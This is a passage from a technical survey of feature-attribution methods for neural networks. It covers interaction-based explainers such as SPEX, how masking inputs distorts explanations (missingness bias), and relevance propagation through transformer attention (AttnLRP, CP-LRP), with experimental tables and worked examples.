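| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | −6.77 | too slow | 0.76 |
| Arithmetic questions, 32–63 words | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic questions, 256–511 words | 0.43 | −5.29 | too slow | 0.48 |
| Several articles, 32–63 sentences | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
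| Several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | −0.31 | too slow | 0.63 |

The third column shows an index that scores all pairs and single features. KernelSHAP's poor results are weak evidence about its usefulness, because Shapley values divide up one output and are not meant to predict others. LIME's results are more informative: an additive surrogate captures a good part of these transformers' behaviour, despite what the theorem might suggest, but leaves 33% to 71% of the variation unexplained in these tests. In the shorter texts, pairs account for most of what SPEX adds.

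These numbers don't describe the immediate neighbourhood of a text, since a random mask hides about half of it. They also can't show that attention causes the gap, because Kang and colleagues didn't run a recurrent network for comparison.

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX identified "never fails" as a positive pair. It also suggested why language models fail a harmless variant of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is already heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. One of the strongest negative influences was the combination of both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever", which is consistent with the model answering the familiar version of the problem. For a Llama 3.2 model that was right only 11.8% of the time, many words in the irrelevant last sentence had negative scores. Removing that sentence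 raised accuracy to 20.8%, so it contributed to the failure but accounted for only a small part of it.

At the setting used for the table, the method needed 27,648 queries for a text of 37 to 92 features and up to 43,008 for the longest texts. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by about a factor of ten at equal fidelity. They noticed that influential groups rarely appear alone. For example, if three words matter together, some of the pairs among them usually do too. Decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones, learn such nested patterns well. ProxySPEX therefore queries the network on random masks, trains the trees to imitate it and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees, which requires no further queries. About 200 coefficients are enough.

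On four datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced the networks' outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than an additive surrogate fitted to the same queries. The additive surrogate stopped improving as the number of queries grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving. ProxySPEX reduced the number of queries by more than it reduced running time, which fell about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

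The nested pattern is an observation about particular networks. Butler and colleagues measured it on 20 inputs from each of two tasks, after running SPEX until its $R^2$ exceeded 0.9. In simulations, the trees did badly when groups of five mattered but none of their smaller subgroups did. Both teams warn that people find interactions harder to read than single scores. SLALOM has an advantage here because it gives two numbers per word and no list of groups, but Kang and colleagues did not include it among their baselines.

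Two later methods use interactions mainly to improve the estimates. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for chosen groups of words to KernelSHAP's regression and converts the result into ordinary Shapley values, so the user still sees one score per word. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which outperformed ProxySPEX at explaining how CLIP matches 200 images with their captions. Each pair had about 60 to 72 image patches and words, and the query limits ranged from 1,000 to 100,000. The comparison used insertion and deletion curves, which depend only on how each method ranks the patches and words.

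## Removing part of an input: why the same mask acts differently on different networks

SPEX and ProxySPEX hide a large part of the text in most of their queries, so their explanations depend on how the network responds to texts full of gaps. Every perturbation method has to define what "absent" means, and different definitions can give the same word scores of opposite sign that both describe the network correctly. The network that averages word values outputs 2 for "great good". The leave-one-out score of "good" is −1 if the explainer deletes the word (the output rises to 3) and +0.5 if it substitutes a neutral token (the output falls to 1.5).

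The architecture determines which of these definitions are possible. This averaging network accepts texts of any length, so it allows both. Many image networks accept only a complete grid of pixels, and researchers first measured the consequences in those networks.

### Blacked-out patches and dropped tokens

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. It needs a value at every pixel, so an explainer can remove a region only by replacing its pixels, usually with black or grey. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a token with a position code. Attention works with any number of tokens, so an engineer can leave out the tokens of the unwanted region. The remaining tokens keep their original position codes.

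In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues compared the two kinds of removal on 10,000 photographs. They blacked out patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and dropped the matching tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, ResNet's predictions had little to do with its original ones. With half of the patches black, they were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ResNet classified a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing, while ViT-S classified it as a flatworm or a sea slug. Jain and colleagues call this distortion *missingness bias*.

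The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet with eight fill colours and measured how much the highest-scoring patches agreed for each of the 28 pairs of colours. Agreement was barely higher than for randomly chosen patches. The explanations of ViT-S necessarily agreed perfectly, because dropping a token involves no colour.

Jain and colleagues ran a more informative test. They removed the patches that each of four explanations scored highest and recorded how often the prediction changed. The explanations were LIME's for the network itself, LIME's for a copy trained from a different random start, LIME's for the other architecture, and a random ranking. For ViT-S, predictions changed most often with the network's own explanation, second most often with the copy's, and rarely with the other two. For ResNet, predictions changed at about the same rate with all four,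 so LIME looked no better than the random ranking.

There are two possible reasons for ResNet's result. LIME may have produced poor explanations because its queries contained black squares, or the test may have failed because its own black squares changed the predictions wherever they fell. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet on images with half of the patches blacked out, its own explanation did best on the test. But retraining changed both the explanations and the test, so the improvement doesn't show which reason was responsible.

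Much of ViT-S's advantage over ResNet came from its tolerance of black squares rather than from token dropping. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for ViT-S as well, and it still did much better than ResNet, though not as well as with dropped tokens. Other vision transformers tolerate black squares less well. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows one that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan but classifies the scan as healthy when black patches cover irrelevant regions and leave the tumour visible.

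### Carrying the mask through a convolutional network

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) introduces *layer masking*, which lets a convolutional network skip regions of an image without retraining. The mask passes through the network along with the image. Before each convolution, the method fills a narrow border inside the masked region with averages of the neighbouring visible values. Without this border, the filters would respond to the sharp edge between image and blank as if it were part of a real object. After the convolution, the method identifies which outputs depended on at least one visible value, and the next layer ignores the others. The averaging step near the end of the network, which normally covers the whole image, covers only the visible part.

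With half of the patches removed at random, ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of images correctly. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve as more patches are removed, so higher is better.

| Order of removal | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most important regions first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least important regions first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

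When patches were covered with black or grey squares, removing them at random did more damage than removing the most important ones first. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the pattern the squares make, since scattered squares resemble a maze, while the important regions tend to lie together. With layer masking, removing the most important patches did the most damage, as expected.

Their experiment with LIME also helps to settle the question that Jain and colleagues left open. They made LIME explanations with black patches, grey patches or layer masking, but always used grey patches for the removal test. After the test removed the 20 top-scoring patches, accuracy was 0.70 for the explanations made with black, 0.61 for grey and 0.33 for layer masking (lower is better). Because the test was the same each time, the explanations themselves must have differed in quality. Layer masking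 gave the best result even though a test with grey patches should favour the explanations made with grey.

The outline of a mask can reveal what the mask covers. If an explainer blacks out exactly the pixels of a pair of sunglasses, the black area is still shaped like sunglasses, and the network may still classify it as such. Balasubramanian and Feizi measured this effect by cutting each object's mask into four pieces and moving them to opposite corners, which keeps the masked area but destroys the outline. Layer masking had the largest gap in accuracy between the original and rearranged masks, which indicates that it leaked the least through the outline. A ResNet trained on images with grey patches handled large grey areas well but still used the outline for classes such as sunglasses.

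Layer masking needs a special version of every layer, so it is not available to someone who can only query the network. Sridhar and colleagues argue that such surgery is often unnecessary because much of the bias is superficial. Their method, MCal, leaves the network alone and corrects its logits, the raw class scores from which it computes probabilities. If $z$ is the list of logits for a masked input, the corrected list is

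$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

Sridhar and colleagues fit the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the network's original prediction for the complete input. On medical images, exam questions and tables of patient data, this often brought the class frequencies closer to their original values than retraining or changing the architecture did. They also found that XGBoost, a decision-tree program with built-in support for missing data, was more biased on two datasets when masked values were left blank than when they were replaced with averages. Presumably the trees had learned too little about blanks in training.

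Matching class frequencies is a weak test, however, because it doesn't show that individual predictions are right. Using one linear correction also limits how much an explanation can improve. If the explainer scores logits, $b$ cancels out of every difference between two outputs, so the new Shapley values for a class are a weighted sum of the old values for all the classes, with the same weights for every feature. The correction cannot restore evidence that the logits have lost. Sridhar and colleagues avoid this limit and get better results by fitting a separate correction for each proportion of missing features.

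### Three ways to remove a word

Removing a word from a text is easy, as Jain and colleagues say in contrasting text with images, but it also moves every later word one place forward. In an example from *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022), a transformer gives "amazing" an attention weight of 0.07. The weight rises to 0.12 when "is" is deleted from the sentence, but only to 0.08 when an "unknown word" token replaces "is". Part of the effect of deleting "is" therefore comes from moving the other words.

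Replacing the word keeps the positions but adds new content. A third option is to mask attention, which leaves the word in place but sets the attention scores that point to it to minus infinity before the softmax. Its weight becomes exactly zero, and the weights of the other words grow so that they still sum to one. If three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first leaves 0.6 and 0.4. Dropping a token but keeping the other position codes has the same effect, so attention masking is the textual equivalent of what Jain and colleagues did with patches. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses attention masking for large language models because deletion would shift positions and might change how the text divides into tokens.

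Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed the same random words from the inputs of two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, in five ways and compared the accuracy that remained. Masking attention and inserting BERT's mask token preserved the most accuracy. On film reviews, deleting words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than masking attention did. Setting word vectors to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token did. Averaging over plausible replacements from a language model regularly left accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method.

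These results may not hold for models that write text from left to right. BERT was trained to fill in masked words, so it learned what its mask token means, but most chatbots never had such training. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, found that mask tokens produce degenerate output in left-to-right models, so they compared deleting words to replacing them with words from other texts. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses padding tokens as filler and avoids the tokens that mark the start or end of a text, because start and end tokens can attract a large share of attention regardless of the text's content.

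Basu and Chakraborty kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, removed the rest, and checked whether this preserved more of the prediction than keeping random tokens did. They tested Llama 3.2 on judging whether one sentence implies another. Explanations based on attention weights beat random tokens 86% of the time when the other tokens were deleted, but only 43% of the time when they were replaced with borrowed words. For a Qwen model on the same task, the figure was about 77% with both methods. Llama and Qwen are transformers of the same general design. The architecture determines which removals are possible, but how a network responds also depends on what it has learned.

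Recurrent networks and state space models have no attention to mask. Deleting a token means skipping one update, so the hidden state passes on unchanged. Replacing the token with a blank still triggers an update. If the blank adds nothing but multiplies the memory by 0.9, ten blanks in a row reduce the memory of everything before them to 35% of its size. An explainer that fills gaps with blanks therefore also weakens the influence of the words before the gap, and it may attribute to the missing words an effect that comes from forgetting earlier ones. Deletion avoids this, but it shortens the distance between the words on either side. The same choice between deletion and replacement arises when TimeSHAP is applied to the fraud detector, where each average event it inserts still updates the hidden state.

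### A forecaster that can skip its inputs

An engineer who can choose the architecture can design it to support removing parts of the input. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, did this with SHAPformer, a transformer that predicts hourly electricity demand for the coming week. Its inputs are the past week's demand and other series such as temperature, holidays and the time of day.

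Replacing parts of such data at random creates impossible situations. If an explainer draws each calendar value separately, Friday noon can follow Monday midnight, and a temperature of 30°C can appear in winter. Replacing values with a fixed baseline is also difficult, because no sequence of weekdays is neutral.

SHAPformer divides its inputs into 13 groups, seven for the past days of demand and one for each of the other series, and can leave out any combination of them. Its first attention step combines the values for each hour into a single vector and gives zero weight to any absent series. Later steps combine the hours and give zero weight to the 24 hours of an absent day. During training, Hertel and colleagues hid each group with a probability of one half, so the network learned to forecast from whatever was left. If the draws were independent, it would have received the complete input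 in only one of every 8,192 examples on average.

Explainers for an ordinary transformer usually have to sample both the subsets of features and the replacements for missing ones. SHAPformer needs no replacements, and 13 groups have only $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ subsets, so Hertel and colleagues run them all. The resulting values are exact in the sense that they have no sampling error, but only for the groups, not for single hours. They are Owen values, a two-level version of Shapley values that first treats the past demand as one unit and then divides its score among the seven days. Hiding a day's demand also hides that day's weather and calendar data, and Hertel and colleagues assume that this has a negligible effect.

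On real demand data from a German grid operator, the times per explanation were as follows.

| Model and explainer | Units scored | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, each value separate | 2,184 | 484.34 |
| Ordinary transformer, grouped values | 13 | 3.54 |
| SHAPformer | 13 | 0.60 |

SHAPformer was about 800 times faster than the standard explainer, but grouping the inputs, which works with any model, accounts for a factor of 137 on its own. Skipping inputs through attention added a factor of six. On synthetic data, with a larger network and one more group, SHAPformer took 21.9 seconds, while the grouped explainer took 7.8 but gave approximate values. Each additional group doubles the number of subsets, so the exact calculation suits a forecaster with a dozen groups but not a text with hundreds of words.

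The network's typical forecast error was 265.9 megawatts, about 1% higher than the ordinary transformer's 263.1. Hertel and colleagues write that training took two to ten times as long as for the comparison networks, but according to the times they list, it took about 13 times as long as for the ordinary transformer.

To check the explanations, they generated demand curves from known rules and computed Shapley values for the rules themselves. SHAPformer's scores were close to these values. It gave two series of pure noise almost no importance and correctly showed that weekends and holidays flatten the daily curve. It underestimated only the effect of the month, which was about as small as the noise in the data. The standard explainer, applied to the ordinary transformer, was less accurate than SHAPformer for past demand, the hour and the weekday.

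This is good evidence that SHAPformer learned the rules and that its explanations reflect them. It is weaker evidence against the standard explainer, because that explainer was applied to a different network, an ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer may have learned to rely on the calendar where the rules used past demand. If so, an explanation that matched the rules would have been wrong about the network. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations may be valid for a model that has learned other dependencies.

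### Generating a realistic replacement

Someone who can only query a finished model can still choose better replacements. GRAIL, Menadjiev and colleagues' method for heartbeats and other signals, regenerates the missing part. It describes each region by a few named features, such as the height and width of a spike. It keeps the observed values of features that are present and draws new values for absent ones from a reference group, by default patients without the condition. A statistical model of plausible curves then redraws the region so that it joins the signal on both sides.

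"Absent" now means "as in a typical healthy patient", so a score measures how much the patient's departure from normal changed the output. A cardiologist may well want to know this. GRAIL lets the user choose the reference group, and a different choice would change what the scores mean.

Realistic replacements can also restore what the explainer removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a photograph of a dog with its snout masked. An image generator will probably fill in a new snout, since that is the most likely completion, and the network's output will barely change. GRAIL's default setting reduces this risk by sampling absent features independently of the ones that remain.

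The generator has to be accurate, too. On real heartbeats, GRAIL's faithfulness score was 0.83 when the test also regenerated the missing regions, and the next-best method scored 0.66. When the test used a cruder replacement, GRAIL scored 0.37 and the best rival 0.52, which contradicts the claim by Menadjiev and colleagues that their method still wins on real data under its rivals' kind of removal. They also tested the generator directly and found that its uncertainty estimates were inaccurate, especially on the data where GRAIL's explanations scored best. GRAIL took 17.9 seconds to explain each heartbeat. A network trained to imitate it was less faithful but about a thousand times faster.

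### Training on the inputs used for explanation

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that it is too late to make repairs once a model is finished. They think an explanation is valid only if the model's training covered the kind of altered inputs used to produce it, because otherwise the explainer measures how the model extrapolates. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring texts in which a mask token has replaced a random share of the tokens, from none to all, so the mask comes to mean "no information at this position". To score a token, they replace it with the mask and record the change in the output's logit. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) had added such masking when adapting a finished model to a new task, while Steerling-8B uses it from the start of training.

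Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. It also has a layer that links its predictions to labelled concepts, so this result reflects the whole design and is weak evidence of how much masking alone reduces performance.

A mask token that the model saw in training can cause a different problem. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* warns that a model trained to fill in masked words will also fill them in during an explanation, which makes their importance scores too low. In "the Eiffel Tower in Paris", the model can predict the last word from the others, so masking "Paris" changes little, even if the model normally uses that word directly. The low score correctly shows that the word adds little information, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the word.

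Hase and colleagues had already made a detailed case for this kind of training. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains a judgement by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation depends on the model's output for the mask token alone, which the sentiment training never covered. That output depends partly on the random starting point and other settings. People expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data, so Hase and colleagues consider such scores misleading. They propose adding a copy of each training example with most of the words missing. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words and nearly erased the differences between kinds of removal.

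The training also changed the explanations. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, a random search found words whose removal lowered the standard model's confidence by 56 points. In the retrained model, the same search lowered confidence by only 32 points. Hase and colleagues take this as a sign that unfamiliar inputs exaggerate the effect of removal. But a model trained to answer with most of the words missing may also have learned to rely less on any one of them, so part of the difference may reflect a change in the model itself.

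SHAPformer relied mostly on past demand, while the ordinary transformer, as measured by two other explainers, relied more on the hour and the weekday, though their forecasts were almost equally accurate. Hertel and colleagues suggest that hiding inputs during training makes a network spread its reliance over inputs that carry the same information, while an ordinary network may rely on an arbitrary few of them. They claim that SHAPformer's explanations are therefore true to both the model and the data. That may be right for SHAPformer, but its explanations reveal little about the ordinary transformer.

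Whether this is a problem depends on which model people use. A grid operator that adopts SHAPformer for its forecasts is explaining the model it uses, and only has to decide whether the explanations are worth the longer training and slightly larger error. But for a bank that has to justify decisions its old fraud model already made, a retrained copy is only a substitute for the model that made them. Jain and colleagues raise this objection to retraining, and Basu and Chakraborty insist on testing a model as deployed for the same reason. The bank has to accept the old model's reactions to unfamiliar inputs as part of its behaviour, but it can try more than one kind of removal before trusting a score.

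## Relevance propagation through attention in transformers

Someone with full access to a transformer can look for an explanation without altering the input. The network already computes an attention weight for every pair of tokens that can interact, so reading those weights as an explanation requires no extra computation.

### Attention weights as explanations

One layer's weights describe only one step of the computation. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, combines the layers by multiplying their weight matrices, starting from the identity matrix:

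$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = A^{(l)}\,\tilde{A}^{(l-1)}$$

Suppose a two-layer network reads two tokens. In both layers, the second token attends equally to both tokens, and the first attends only to itself. Rollout gives the first token 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the credit for the second token's final vector. The full method also averages over attention heads, and it adds the identity matrix at each layer because every position keeps a copy of its own earlier vector.

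Rollout produces the same map for every output, so a film review gets the same explanation for "positive" and "negative". It also ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which transformers performed surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns in place of learned ones. Much of a prediction must therefore come from the parts that rollout ignores.

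The best-known dispute about attention weights began before rollout and mostly concerned recurrent networks with a single attention layer. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported that the weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance. They also often found very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights independently of the parameters that normally compute them, so training might not be able to produce a model with such weights. They also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions are based mainly on experiments and cites later work in which attention's value as an explanation depends on the task.

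Attention weights are also never negative, so a large weight cannot show whether a word supports the output or counts against it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested nine explainers by removing the part of the input with the largest score and checking whether the model's confidence moved in the direction that the score implied. Explainers with scores of only one sign, such as raw attention, did worst. Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients, which can be positive or negative, corrected many of the errors.

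### Passing the score backward

LRP starts from the output instead, usually a logit, and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. It aims at *conservation*, meaning that the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total. For a linear layer with outputs $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the standard method is the epsilon rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

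Each input gets a share of $R_j$ in proportion to what it added to $z_j$, and the small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 8 and −3 to a unit whose relevance is 10, they get 16 and −6. The bias $b_j$ also takes a share, so conservation holds only if the total includes the biases. Relevance passes unchanged through an activation function such as ReLU, because it has one input and one output. In a network of only linear layers without biases, the scores equal the leave-one-out scores for setting each input to zero.

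Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identified where a transformer breaks conservation. Because Gradient×Input can also be written as a set of layer-by-layer rules, they could compare the total relevance before and after each layer, and they found two places where the totals didn't match.

Attention multiplies each value vector by a weight that also depends on the input. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, their product is 2. Doubling either factor doubles the product, so Gradient×Input assigns the full 2 to each, and the total relevance is 4, twice the product. The epsilon rule does the same if it is applied to each factor in turn with the other treated as a fixed weight. The softmax that produces the weights causes a separate problem. When all $N$ of its inputs are zero, its outputs are still $1/N$ each, so part of the output is not due to any input.

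The second is LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard spread. Doubling all its inputs barely changes its outputs, so the Gradient×Input scores before the step add up to almost zero, whatever they added up to after it. With typical settings, the total before the step is about a millionth of the total after it.

### Two sets of rules for attention

Ali and colleagues solved both problems by treating the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants while computing the explanation. Attention then becomes a linear layer, and the epsilon rule applies:

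$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the weight of token $i$ in output $y_j$. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It is easy to program because it only requires ignoring the gradients of the constants and running ordinary Gradient×Input. Researchers had already used the same idea for the gates of LSTMs.

The cost of the simplification is that queries and keys get no relevance. A word may matter because it directs attention toward another word, and CP-LRP gives it no credit for that. AttnLRP does. It divides the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value, and passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. If $z_i$ are the numbers that enter the softmax and $s_i$ the weights that leave it, the rule is

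$$R(z_i) = z_i\Bigl(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)\Bigr)$$

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's rule for the softmax is Gradient×Input. The rule does not preserve total relevance, and AttnLRP assigns the remainder to a bias, as it would in a linear layer.

In an invented example, two tokens have softmax inputs of 1.10 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Their values are 4 and −2, so attention returns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

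| Recipient of relevance | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first token | 3 | 1.5 |
| Value of the second token | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Queries and keys | 0 | 0.62 |
| Bias of the softmax | 0 | 0.63 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Forcing the softmax to pass on all of the relevance is worse than losing a quarter of it to a bias. In one example from *AttnLRP*, a question to Llama 2 about Mount Everest, two earlier methods that pass everything on produced scores as large as $10^{15}$, while the scores from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

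Arras and colleagues also found a short way to program AttnLRP. They replace each product $ab$ with $\tfrac12 ab + \tfrac12 ab$ and tell the software to ignore the gradient of the second half. The network's output stays the same, but each factor gets half the credit. This version ran 1.5 to 2 times faster than the original software. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules, in a similar gradient form, to transformers that forecast time series.

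### Accuracy and cost

The main test in *AttnLRP* removes parts of the input in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measures the area between the two output curves. A random ranking scores about zero, and a higher score is better.

| Explainer | Vision transformer | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |
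| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | not run | not run |

KernelSHAP is the only black-box explainer in the table. AtMan also perturbs the model, but by turning down attention to one token at a time, which requires access to the attention layers. The paper claims a large margin over perturbation methods, but the language results show this only for AtMan, because KernelSHAP needed too much compute to run on large language models.

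On images, AttnLRP beat KernelSHAP for all three vision transformers in the paper. However, KernelSHAP scored about 100 regions per image, so it could not rank the pixels within a region as AttnLRP could. AttnLRP also used an extra rule for images that boosts positive contributions to reduce noise, and the strength of the boost has to suit the model. The architecture-specific CP-LRP scored 6.06 with this rule, nearly as much as AttnLRP, but did much worse than KernelSHAP on the same network without it.

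AttnLRP's treatment of products made more difference in language models that contain more of them. In Mixtral, some feed-forward layers multiply two signals, and a softmax decides which of several sub-networks process each token. When Mixtral answered questions about a passage, the token that AttnLRP scored highest belonged to the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. Replacing CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's one component at a time raised the figure from 50% to 70% after attention, 78% after the feed-forward products and 96% after the routing. In Flan-T5, which has only ordinary attention, AttnLRP reached 94% and CP-LRP 91%. These percentages measure plausibility, since a model may need other parts of the passage to find the answer.

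AttnLRP needs about one backward pass, while even a leave-one-out explanation needs one query per token. But relevance propagation uses more memory, because it has to keep or recompute the network's intermediate results. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a full context of 4,096 tokens, it needed more memory than a machine with four 40 GB processors had, though perturbation methods could run on that machine.

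The backward pass also scores every unit inside the network. When the language model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", AttnLRP identified a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. Switching that neuron off and amplifying another that responds to sweets changed the continuation to "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". The relevance scores narrowed a very large number of neurons to a few candidates, but intervening on a neuron is a better check of its role than its score alone.

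Arras and colleagues tested explainers on a task in which a model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They checked how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. Besides CP-LRP and AttnLRP, they included ALTI-Logit, which treats attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does, but does not trace relevance back through the feed-forward layers.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
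|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 86.7% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 88.5% | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 69.0% | 69.0% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 61.4% | 74.7% | 88.5% |
| BERT base | not run | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| BERT large | not run | 56.0% | 64.1% |

Arras and colleagues could not explain why the best explainer changes with the model family. Products in the feed-forward layers do not account for all the results. Llama's layers contain them and GPT-2's do not, which would fit the results for Mixtral, but BERT's do not either, and AttnLRP still beat CP-LRP on BERT. The test also assumes that a model which picks the right verb form does so by using the subject, when another word such as "these" may indicate the right form. Rules written for the transformer architecture have not produced one explainer that is best for all transformers.

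### The regrouped product

You and colleagues raise a more basic objection with the function $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at the point (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A program can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two. AttnLRP halves the relevance at each multiplication, so the grouping determines the scores:

| Explanation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, computed as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
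| AttnLRP, computed as $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the first grouping, the final multiplication assigns 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the intermediate product, whose share is then split between $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the second, $x_1$ receives 12, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ share the other 12. The relevance scores differ even though the function, output and gradients are identical, so AttnLRP violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues showed in 2017 that older versions of LRP also violate it when two equivalent networks arrange their ReLU operations differently.

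The example matters in practice because some transformers drop the softmax to save time. Attention is then the product $QK^{T}V$, which a program can compute as $(QK^{T})V$ or $Q(K^{T}V)$, and the second is faster for long sequences. You et al. trained a small network of this kind on handwritten digits and ran it both ways with the same weights. Leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients each gave identical scores for the two versions, but AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Reordering the multiplication to speed up the model would therefore have changed AttnLRP's explanations without changing any predictions.

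However, invariance did not guarantee agreement with leave-one-out. Integrated Gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out scores, while AttnLRP's correlations were close to zero for both versions.

You et al. then compared the two sets of attention rules on BERT models for two film review datasets, SST, which has short texts, and IMDB, which has much longer ones. They calculated leave-one-out scores by masking attention to one token at a time. The removal score is again the area between two removal curves.

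| Explainer | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal score | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP correlated much more strongly with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP did slightly better on the removal test. You et al. describe this as the general pattern, but on IMDB the two methods' correlations were nearly equal and CP-LRP did better on the removal test.

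They blame the softmax rule. AttnLRP relies on the softmax gradient, which is a poor guide to the effect of removing one token when the softmax inputs are large but similar. Using CP-LRP's rule in only some of BERT's 12 layers helped most in the middle and later layers. This fits their explanation, but CP-LRP also sends all the relevance to the values instead of half, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the softmax rule from the effect of how relevance is split in products.

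Leave-one-out is also a doubtful standard. In the product example its scores add up to 72, three times the output. On IMDB it did far worse on the removal test than either version of LRP, probably because the verdict is repeated in a long review and no single word is essential. An explainer that matched leave-one-out perfectly would share this weakness. CP-LRP's better correlation with leave-one-out on SST shows that it predicts the effect of removing one word from a short text, but not that it is more faithful in general. In the verb test on BERT, CP-LRP did worse than the other version.

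### The function or the computation

People can disagree about the regrouped product because some think an explanation should depend only on a network's function, while others think it should also depend on how the network computes that function. The first group can argue that an attribution compares an output with what it would have been for a different input, and two networks that agree on every input agree on all such comparisons. On this view, any difference between their explanations must come from something else, in this case the placement of brackets. A bank could rewrite its fraud model to run faster and then give a customer different reasons for the same decision. Black-box explainers avoid this problem, apart from sampling noise, because they use only the network's inputs and outputs.

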